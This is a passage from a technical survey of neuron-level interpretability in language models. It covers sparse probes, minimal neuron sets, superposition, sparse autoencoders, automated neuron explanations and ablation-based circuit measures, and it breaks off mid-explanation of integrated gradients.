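With a distance limit of 0.7, they could remove 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy over their tasks. This left about 1,500 of BERT's 9,984 neurons. However, a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron's activations account for 9% of the variance in the other's, so most of the removed neurons need not be near-copies of the ones that remain. The result shows that about 1,500 neurons carry enough information for these tasks, but a random 1,500 might also be enough.

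At a stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from only one layer or from adjacent layers. This is probably partly because the study counts the dimensions of each layer's output as neurons. Each block adds its results to the vector it receives, so a dimension can pass from one layer to the next with little change. MLP activations aren't carried forward like this, so the 85% figure may not apply to them.

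Clustering removes neurons that resemble others, while ranking also removes those that are irrelevant to the task. Dalvi and colleagues first chose the lowest layers that were sufficient, then combined the two methods. For parts of speech in BERT, using only the embedding layer and the two layers above it left 2,304 neurons. Clustering and ranking reduced these to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%.

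### How small the sets are

Durrani and colleagues searched for minimal sets of neurons in BERT, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo. ELMo is an early language model built on a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer version. The four tasks were tagging parts of speech, tagging meanings (such as locations and events), chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases, and CCG supertagging, which gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with its neighbours. Each cell gives the size of the set with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, followed by the size with a tolerance of 2 points.

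| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Meanings | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |
| All neurons in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the tolerance. In T-ELMo, accepting another 1.5 points of error reduced the set for CCG supertagging from 2,365 neurons to 716. Sets from different models are closer in absolute size than as a share of each model's neurons. For example, chunking required about 1,000 neurons in both BERT and ELMo, which is 10% of BERT's neurons and 32% of ELMo's.

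Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax requires more neurons than parts of speech or word meanings because it is more complex. It may also require more because CCG supertagging, the syntax task, has many more labels, and the ranking picks neurons for every label. Within a task, some labels need fewer neurons than others. For example, interjections need fewer than plural proper nouns. The neurons for parts of speech were mostly in the lower layers and those for CCG supertagging in the higher ones, except in BERT, where they were spread throughout the network.

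The 2020 redundancy study searched for minimal sets in BERT but let accuracy fall by up to 3% of its full value, or nearly 3 points. It found sets of 290 neurons for parts of speech, 330 for meanings, 750 for chunking and 330 for CCG supertagging. The first three are larger than the sets Durrani and colleagues found when they allowed a loss of only 2 points. Allowing a larger loss cannot increase the true minimum on the same data, so at least some of these searches probably missed smaller sets. The two studies chose the penalties differently, which could change the ranking of neurons.

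For tasks that classify whole sentences, the sets in BERT were much smaller. Ten neurons were enough to recognize duplicate questions and 30 to tell positive from negative film reviews, while deciding whether one short text implies another took 320. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the higher layers form a few rich features for a whole sentence. For these tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on each task, then read the activations from a special token that the fine-tuning trains to represent the answer. The set of ten neurons is therefore weak evidence of how the original BERT represents duplicate questions.

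### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set in advance the maximum number of neurons, k, that each probe could use from a single layer. They varied k from 256 down to 1. They probed for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of famous people. The probes used MLP activations from seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

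They first discarded the neurons whose average activations differed least between examples with the feature and examples without it. For larger values of k, they trained a probe on the remaining neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated the process. For small values, they used an optimization algorithm that can prove that no other set of k neurons among the candidates would fit the training data better.

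Some single neurons in the middle layers were active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in patent documents. Many neurons responded to each compound word, such as "social security", but they also responded to a large number of unrelated phrases, so only a combination of several neurons identified the compound reliably. Superposition would produce this pattern. On average, it took fewer neurons to identify a feature in larger models. The number changed little with model size for parts of speech and compound words, and it rose for some of the simplest features, such as capitalization.

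Gurnee and colleagues measured their probes by the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where P is precision, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and R is recall, the share of real cases that it finds. The score depends on the examples in the dataset. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings.

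For example, suppose a neuron is active on 95% of title tokens and 0.1% of other tokens. In a dataset with 1,000 of each, it is active on 950 title tokens and one other token, and its F1 is 0.97. In a corpus with 1,000 title tokens and a million others, it is active on 950 title tokens and 1,000 others. Its precision is now 49%, although the neuron hasn't changed.

The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that responds to people's names in general will look like a neuron for politicians. So will a neuron that responds to anything political, if the negative examples are other people's names.

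### Tests on newer models

*H-Neurons* (2025) used an L1 probe to find neurons that predict hallucination, the production of answers with no basis in fact. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. The probe's inputs were scores, one for each of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons, estimating how much that neuron contributed to its layer's output.

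The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from web searches (NQ-Open). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| | Neurons selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 |

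These sets are tiny compared with those from 2020, but they are not minimal in the same sense. Their size depends on the strength of the L1 penalty, while the size of the 2020 sets depended on a tolerance relative to a probe that uses all the neurons. The set for NQ-Open, with four neurons, was the smallest and the least accurate.

The BioASQ result confirms that a handful of neurons in a recent model can predict a property very well. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also used an L1 probe to predict whether sentences are grammatical, on models including OLMo-3-7B. The probe selected neurons from many layers, with the highest concentration in the last one. This resembles the earlier finding that information about syntax is mostly in the higher layers.

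### Random neurons can do nearly as well

A small set of neurons that predicts a property is less remarkable if other sets of the same size predict it about as well. Durrani and colleagues found signs of this for CCG supertagging when they kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero in the classifier's input. The top neurons gave an accuracy of 75.1%, and random ones gave 71.1%. The gap was much larger for parts of speech, where the figures were 90.2% and 28.5%. In 2023, Vedant Nanda and colleagues described a similar pattern in vision models, which they called diffused redundancy. They found that a large enough random subset of a layer's neurons can do nearly as well as the whole layer.

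In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested this for hallucination in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They read the MLP activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They ranked each neuron by how much its average contribution differed between questions the model went on to answer truthfully and those on which it hallucinated. Then they trained probes on sets of several thousand neurons. The table gives the AUROC.

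| Neurons in the probe | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. The lowest-ranked neurons performed almost at chance, so neurons are not all equally informative. One likely explanation for the random sets' advantage is that the top neurons carry overlapping information. The method scores each neuron separately, so if 100 neurons carry the same information, all 100 rank highly even though the probe gains little from the last 99. A random set includes weaker neurons, but the information they carry is more varied.

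Selecting neurons was more useful for small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with random sets from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected sets did better than the random average in every model at every size, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they did better at sizes up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama 3, but at no size in Qwen2.5.

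Single neurons can also stand out. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) counts the dimensions of attention heads as neurons. In four of five models, the best neuron had an AUROC of at least 0.969, while random neurons averaged 0.65 to 0.75. But those averages were only 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations below the best neuron's score, so some other neurons may have come close. Unlike a detector based on the full head, one based on the single neuron did not work well on new data.

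To show that a property depends on a particular set of neurons, researchers need to compare that set with random sets of the same size. The evidence for such dependence is much better for sets of ten or twenty neurons than for sets of a thousand.

### Different methods pick different neurons

If particular neurons encoded a property, different ranking methods should find the same ones. Fan and colleagues compared methods in 2023 and found an overlap of just over 60%. Some more recent comparisons show less agreement. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish machine-written from human-written text, and found that an L1 probe and a test of each neuron individually selected largely different sets.

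*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of finding language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the resulting sets, LAPE and SLN, contain 199 and 143 neurons in the first six layers but share only 45.

In Gemma 3 4B, changing the penalty greatly changed which neurons were selected. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 selected neurons over the three sets of questions, including ten from a repeat run on TriviaQA. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, only three of the 22 were still among the top neurons. They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data and compared the selected sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of eight neurons that share six have a similarity of 0.6. The average similarity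 was between 0.45 and 0.69.

Correlated neurons can explain much of this disagreement. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 (positive or negative) with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. If several neurons carry nearly the same information, a small change in the data or method can change which of them the probe selects without affecting its accuracy.

Probes that use different neurons can also work on each other's data. The probes for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, but the one trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so the two sets of neurons seem to carry some of the same information. Cavus and colleagues suggest treating the selected neurons as representatives of larger clusters, and recommend testing for correlations before claiming to have located a behaviour in particular neurons.

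This reply supports the claim that the neurons contain the information the probes find, but it doesn't show that any individual neuron is important. Listing clusters of neurons, and how often the method selects a neuron from each, would give a more stable result.

### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov raised two further problems in 2021. The first is that a probe's accuracy depends on both the ranking of the neurons and the quality of the classifier, so a good classifier can hide a poor ranking. Gurnee and colleagues address this with their optimization algorithm, which proves that the selected set is the best one for small k. The proof covers only the neurons that remain after the initial filter, which could remove a neuron that is useless alone but valuable in combination. For example, a neuron's activations might match the noise in another neuron, which would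 let the classifier subtract that noise.

The second problem, which applies to probes in general, is that the model may not use the information a neuron encodes. For example, a translation model's activations may encode a word's position in the sentence only because earlier layers processed it, even if no later computation depends on it. Control tasks do not solve this problem, because they test whether the probe has memorized the labels, not whether the model uses the information.

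Gurnee and colleagues accept that probing gives little insight into causes. They argue that a probe limited to a few neurons is better evidence that the model represents a feature than a probe on many neurons, because the smaller probe cannot easily construct a feature that the model does not represent explicitly. The model may still not use the feature, so they also ablated some of their neurons in the model.

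In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) probed four open models on medical questions and detected hallucination with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, but changing the neurons most closely associated with hallucination did not reliably reduce it. They describe the signal as distributed and redundant, so other neurons may have carried the same information when they changed the selected ones. The selected neurons may also just reflect something that makes a question hard, such as an unfamiliar drug name, without causing the wrong answer.

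Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero and report a statistically significant effect, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Removing neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy, if it has any effect. Setting random neurons in the same layers to zero gave 48.2%, only one point higher than with the selected neurons. The selected neurons predict hallucination well, but this experiment gives little reason to think they cause it.

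## What superposition implies for counting and removing neurons

Neuron coverage, corpus surveys and sparse probes all treat the neuron as the unit to count, rank or discard. Many interpretability researchers think it may be the wrong unit. In their view, a network represents features, or properties of the input such as "written in French" or "name of a disease", and may spread each feature over many neurons that also help represent other features. The number of active neurons would then not reliably show how many features a set of inputs contains, and removing one neuron could damage several features.

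### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is polysemantic. In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is one possible cause. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, define it as the case in which a system linearly represents more concepts than it has neurons. "Linearly" means that each feature has a fixed direction and the activations are a weighted sum of these directions:

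$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i, \qquad m > n$$

Here a is the list of n activations, f_i is the strength of feature i in the input, and d_i is the feature's direction, which sets how much the feature adds to each neuron's activation. If there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature.

An earlier version of that work, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), uses "superposition" more broadly, for any representation in which concepts combine by addition. In one demonstration, adding an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives roughly its activations for a picture of both. A network with fewer features than neurons could also pass this test, so passing it doesn't establish superposition in the narrower sense.

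*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 essay by Lawrence Chan, gives two reasons why many features can share the same neurons with little interference. First, a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. For example, an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.008, compared with zero for a right angle. Second, features are sparse. Any one input contains only a few of them, so the small overlaps rarely add up to much.

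Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features from the activations. According to compressed sensing theory, if at most k of m features are present and their directions are suitable, the number of neurons required grows roughly in proportion to k log(m/k). If at most 10 of 100,000 features are present, k log(m/k) is about 92 using natural logarithms, so a few hundred neurons might be enough.

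### Two neurons and three features

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features along the directions (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The table shows the neurons' activations when each feature present has a strength of 1.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Coverage at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 50% |
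| First and third | 1 | 1 | 100% |

An input with only the second feature gives 100% coverage, so a tester who stopped there would never have tried the first and third features.

Coverage can also miss a feature completely. If 100 neurons share a feature equally, a feature strength of 1 gives each neuron an activation of only 0.1, and none passes the threshold.

Setting neuron 1 to zero erases the first feature, because (1, 0) becomes (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features. The third feature is unaffected. The second becomes (0, 0.7), the same as for the third feature at a strength of 0.7. Suppose the next layer reads each feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction and adding up the results. Before the removal, an input with the second feature gives readings of 0.7, 0.98 and 0.7 for the three features, so the second is highest. Afterwards the readings are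 0, 0.49 and 0.7, so the third is highest and the next layer responds as if the input had the third feature instead of the second.

If removing neuron 1 makes the model worse, a researcher can't tell from this alone whether the task needed the first feature or the second. When 100 neurons share a feature equally, removing one takes away only 1% of the squared length of the feature's direction, so ablating neurons one at a time may show almost no effect on any feature.

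Superposition also affects minimal neuron sets. If the features vary in strength, an activation of 0.7 in neuron 1 could come from the second feature at full strength or from the first at 0.7. A probe needs both neurons to tell these apart, so the minimal set for either feature is the whole layer, even though neither neuron is specific to the second feature. The compound words in the study by Gurnee and colleagues may be a real example.

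### Counts that depend on the basis

A layer's coordinates, or basis, can change a neuron count even without superposition. Take a layer whose output has two dimensions, and an input for which that output is (1, 0). At a threshold of 0.5, coverage is 50%. Now rotate the output by 45 degrees:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 \\ 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

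Both dimensions now pass the threshold, so coverage is 100%. If the next step multiplies the output by a matrix W, replacing W with WR⁻¹ cancels the rotation, so the network computes the same function even though coverage has doubled.

Criteria without a threshold have the same problem. Suppose the first dimension has a variance of 2 over the test inputs and the second doesn't vary. The covariance score NLC is 2/4, or 0.5. After the rotation, both variances and the covariance between the two dimensions are 1, so NLC is 4/4, or 1. A linear probe that uses both dimensions is equally accurate before and after the rotation, but a probe may now need both dimensions to read a property that one carried alone.

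This concern applies to studies that count the dimensions of a layer's output as neurons, as Dalvi, Durrani, Sekhon and their colleagues did with BERT. Normalization in a real transformer limits which rotations leave its function exactly unchanged, but it gives much less reason than an elementwise nonlinearity does to expect one feature per dimension.

MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Suppose the values entering a ReLU are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The order of the two operations therefore changes the result, which gives MLP activations their privileged basis.

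Even in this basis, the size of an activation can be arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's function, but a neuron whose highest activation was 0.2 now reaches 2 and passes a threshold of 0.5. This rescaling doesn't affect whether a neuron is ever above zero, and it doesn't affect KMNC, which divides up each neuron's own range.

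*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to the freedom to change basis. It cites neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier, including one that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. But these neurons are averages of ReLU outputs, so this freedom can't be the whole explanation. The paper accepts that nonlinear activations concentrate some meaning in single neurons, though not enough to remove polysemanticity.

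### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but training may not produce that alignment. Chan trained networks on small tasks for which the best possible network gives each feature its own neuron. The trained networks often settled on slightly worse solutions that mixed features. Networks wide enough to solve the tasks perfectly still tended to learn polysemantic neurons, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the mixing in these wider networks.

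Correlated features are another possible cause. If two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, the network can use one neuron for a combination of both. People who don't notice the correlation will think the neuron responds to unrelated things. Chan doubts that this explains the most obvious cases in language models, where the patterns are almost certainly unrelated.

Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. Multiplication can be written as

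$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

so a network with one layer of ReLU neurons can approximate it with neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find a neuron that is active when either is large, and may call it polysemantic. Yet there are only two inputs and Chan's example has four neurons, so the network has no need for superposition. One could also argue that x + y is the real feature and that the researcher started with the wrong list.

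What a researcher can do about polysemanticity depends on its cause. If a layer has fewer features than neurons, some rotation of the activations could give each feature its own coordinate, and counting coordinates would make sense again. No rotation can do this under superposition, because the layer has more features than coordinates. Chan thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and admits to having no clear demonstration of the other causes in those models.

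### Comparing neurons with learned features

The best-known evidence against neurons as units comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model with a single transformer layer. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

and training minimizes

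$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term makes the reconstruction â close to the original activations a. The second term keeps most of the feature strengths in f at zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so the method is meant to recover the sum in the definition of superposition.

The researchers obtained more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, with separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which units were neurons scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0, while Bricken and colleagues considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The features also scored higher than the neurons when one language model described each unit and another predicted its activations from the description. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) report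 in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that experiments with human participants also favoured learned dictionaries over neurons in vision models.

This is good evidence that the features are easier to describe than the neurons, but weaker evidence that the model computes with the features. There were about eight times as many features as neurons, so each could cover a narrower range of text, and the training objective rewards units that are rarely active. Narrow, rarely active units would probably be easier to describe whether or not the model used them.

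### Testing written explanations of neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual values. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activations.

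A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the explanation.

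The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fit. The average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron, explained as "four-digit years", was active on "1959" in a sentence about Castro but not on "2003" in another sentence. It was also active in a sentence about redesigning a website.

An explanation with such errors can still score highly because each score came from only ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is only about 0.5%, so the explanation will probably get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

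The F1 figure may slightly understate how accurate the explanations are, because GPT-4 wrote them from the neurons' strongest activations, while the test counted any activation above zero. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to years and weakly to many other things.

Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict whether text fits an explanation. The probes used either neurons with similar explanations or random neurons, all from the same layer. The table shows the F1 scores.

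| Neurons in the probe | Similar explanations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The explanations helped to pick a single neuron, but with 16 neurons a random choice was nearly as good. Superposition could produce this result because it spreads information about each concept widely through a layer, but ordinary redundancy could also produce it.

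Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. For a neuron supposed to represent years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from the same sentence about another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons control the answer this way. The test is demanding because, if several neurons represent the year, changing one leaves the others with their original values. The result does rule out the simplest reading of an explanation, that one neuron holds the concept and the rest of the model reads it from that neuron.

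### Splitting a neuron's activity into several meanings

One reply is to keep explaining individual neurons but allow each to have more than one meaning. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collect texts that strongly activate a neuron and have a language model list every plausible reason for the activation. They break this description into single conditions, group similar conditions into clusters, and treat each cluster as one meaning. A language model then rewrites the explanation of each meaning several times, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations as feedback. The table gives the range of results across the four layers tested in each model.

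| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting helped in every layer. But both columns give scores from after the split into meanings, so the table shows the benefit of rewriting rather than of splitting. Even the best score, 0.66, corresponds to only 44% of the variance. The number of meanings also depends on how many reasons the language model lists and how the clustering groups them, so it is hard to know whether Llama's neurons really have twice as many meanings as Qwen's.

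If the split is right, a single activation covers only one of a neuron's meanings. A coverage score could instead count each pairing of a neuron with one of its meanings, so fully covering a neuron with five meanings would require five kinds of input. However, *NeuronScope* considers only high activations, so it would miss meanings that go with weaker ones.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) suggests that weaker activations may have their own meanings. It reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to produce activations in ranges with little overlap. For example, a neuron's activation might usually fall between 2 and 3 on legal terms and between 5 and 6 on medical terms. A threshold of 1 would count the neuron as active in both cases, while KMNC could separate them. But a single activation value can't distinguish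 hundreds of concepts this way, and two concepts present together could push it into a range that belongs to neither.

### A common pattern behind the list

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the GPT-2 XL explanations with Bills, goes further in the 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*. According to Shilov and colleagues, the essay proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization across related patterns". On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things follow a common pattern that researchers have missed.

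A hypothetical neuron first learns to respond to an opening bracket, then also to an opening quotation mark, and later to the phrase "on the one hand". Each of these starts something that needs a second half. A neuron that represents this would have one meaning, so it would be correct to count it once, even though the tokens look unrelated in a list.

A clever enough observer can find a common pattern in almost any list, so the description has to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. In the made-up case, the neuron should also respond to an unclosed HTML tag and stop responding once the bracket closes. A well-known candidate for this kind of test is a neuron in a vision model that responds to cats and cars, since both might count as sleek. According to the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, researchers who looked for such a shared pattern didn't find one.

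One failure doesn't refute a claim about "much" polysemanticity, and some newer evidence supports Cammarata's view. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tigges, Cammarata and others, in which short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model, based partly on the neurons' connections, predicted when they activated strongly. To settle how common shared patterns are, researchers would need to test descriptions of randomly chosen neurons on kinds of text that weren't used to write the descriptions. Anthropic's neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean would be a hard case.

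### Features in random transformers

The evidence for learned features also has a weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of them with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained token vectors, while others had all their weights randomized. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector.

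They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain them. The model then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activate the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random transformers were similar, while the control scored close to chance. Random transformers have learned nothing about language, so a high score can't by itself show that a feature is part of a learned computation.

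The scores were more informative for small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. In every layer of random transformers, most features responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties.

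Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of many sparse features, and that a random network preserves this structure or adds to it. An autoencoder could then find real regularities in the text without finding anything the model had learned to do with them.

This weakens the argument that features are the right unit because they are easier to explain. It doesn't show that neurons are better, since Heap and colleagues did not score neurons, and their autoencoders worked on the vectors passed between blocks rather than on MLP activations. Comparing how few units of each kind preserve a model's behaviour when the others are ablated would be more informative. Arora and colleagues found that, for subject–verb agreement, sets of MLP neurons could be about as small as sets of learned features.

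## Removing neurons to test what the model needs

Probes can find small sets of neurons that carry a piece of information, while ablation can find small sets that the model needs for a task. The size of a set found by ablation depends on how researchers rank the neurons, what they replace the removed ones with, and which parts of the model they leave intact.

### From a ranking to a curve

The usual procedure has five steps:

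1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. For verb agreement, this could be the model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is". Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.
2. Use attribution to score every neuron on a set of training prompts.
3. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores and ablate the others.
4. Measure the behaviour on new prompts.
5. Repeat with different values of k and plot the results.

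Researchers call a set of units that carries out a task a circuit, and some include the connections between the units. Two common measures of a set S are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(N \setminus S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(S) is the measured behaviour when only the neurons in S keep their own activations, N is the set of all neurons in the scope of the test, and ∅ is the empty set. A faithfulness near 1 means that S is sufficient. A completeness near 0 means that ablating S does as much damage as ablating everything, so S is necessary. (Despite the name, lower completeness is better.) Suppose the difference between the two logits is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If it is 3.8 with S alone and 0.4 without S, the faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.1.

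A curve of faithfulness against the number of neurons kept is more informative than a single set size. If faithfulness is 0.8 with 50 neurons and 0.95 with 200, a researcher could report either 50 or 200 as the size of the minimal set. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some neurons push the model away from the right answer and ablating them helps.

### What replaces a removed neuron

Suppose three neurons raise the logit of "are" after "The parents". The table gives their contributions after "The parents", after "The parent", and on average over ordinary text. The first two neurons are active so rarely that their averages round to zero.

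| The neuron responds to | "The parents" | "The parent" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Places where a verb comes next | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All text | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The full logit is 10. With zero ablation, the plural neuron alone has a faithfulness of 4/10, or 40%. Adding the verb neuron raises this to 70%, and all three neurons are needed to reach 90%.

With mean ablation, the third neuron still contributes 3 when ablated, so the baseline is 3. Keeping only the plural neuron gives a logit of 7 and a faithfulness of (7 − 3)/(10 − 3), or 57%. Keeping the verb neuron as well raises faithfulness to 100%.

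Resampled ablation takes the replacement values from another input. If that input is "The parent", the baseline is 6 and the plural neuron alone restores the full 10. The minimal set therefore has three, two or one neurons, depending only on the type of ablation.

All of these answers are valid. Zero ablation finds every neuron that contributes to the logit, while mean ablation finds those that distinguish this prompt from ordinary text. Resampling from a near-identical prompt, often called a counterfactual, finds only the neurons that distinguish the two prompts. The single neuron in the last set is enough to make the model choose a plural verb, but the model needs other neurons to predict a verb at all.

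Each method also has side effects. Like zero, a mean may be a value that the rest of the network doesn't normally receive. For example, a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 can have a mean of 5, which never occurs. Counterfactual values do occur individually, but mixing activations from two prompts can produce a combination that doesn't normally occur. Some of these values also support "is", so using them can do more than remove support for "are".

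The choice can affect the quality of a circuit as well as its size. Arora and colleagues compare methods on a benchmark that measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here C_k is the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model's connections. A simple gradient-based method scored 0.08 with counterfactual values and 0.15 with mean values, averaged over five tasks, while a random choice scored 0.74. This benchmark's connections run between whole attention heads and MLPs, so the scores may not apply to single neurons.

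### Two changes that made neuron circuits smaller

On a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, although many researchers have assumed that neuron circuits must be much larger. Counting MLP activations instead of MLP outputs made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than the feature circuits. A better way of ranking neurons removed the remaining difference.

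The usual ranking method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in n steps from its value v′ on a counterfactual prompt to its value v on the original one. It averages the gradient along the way:

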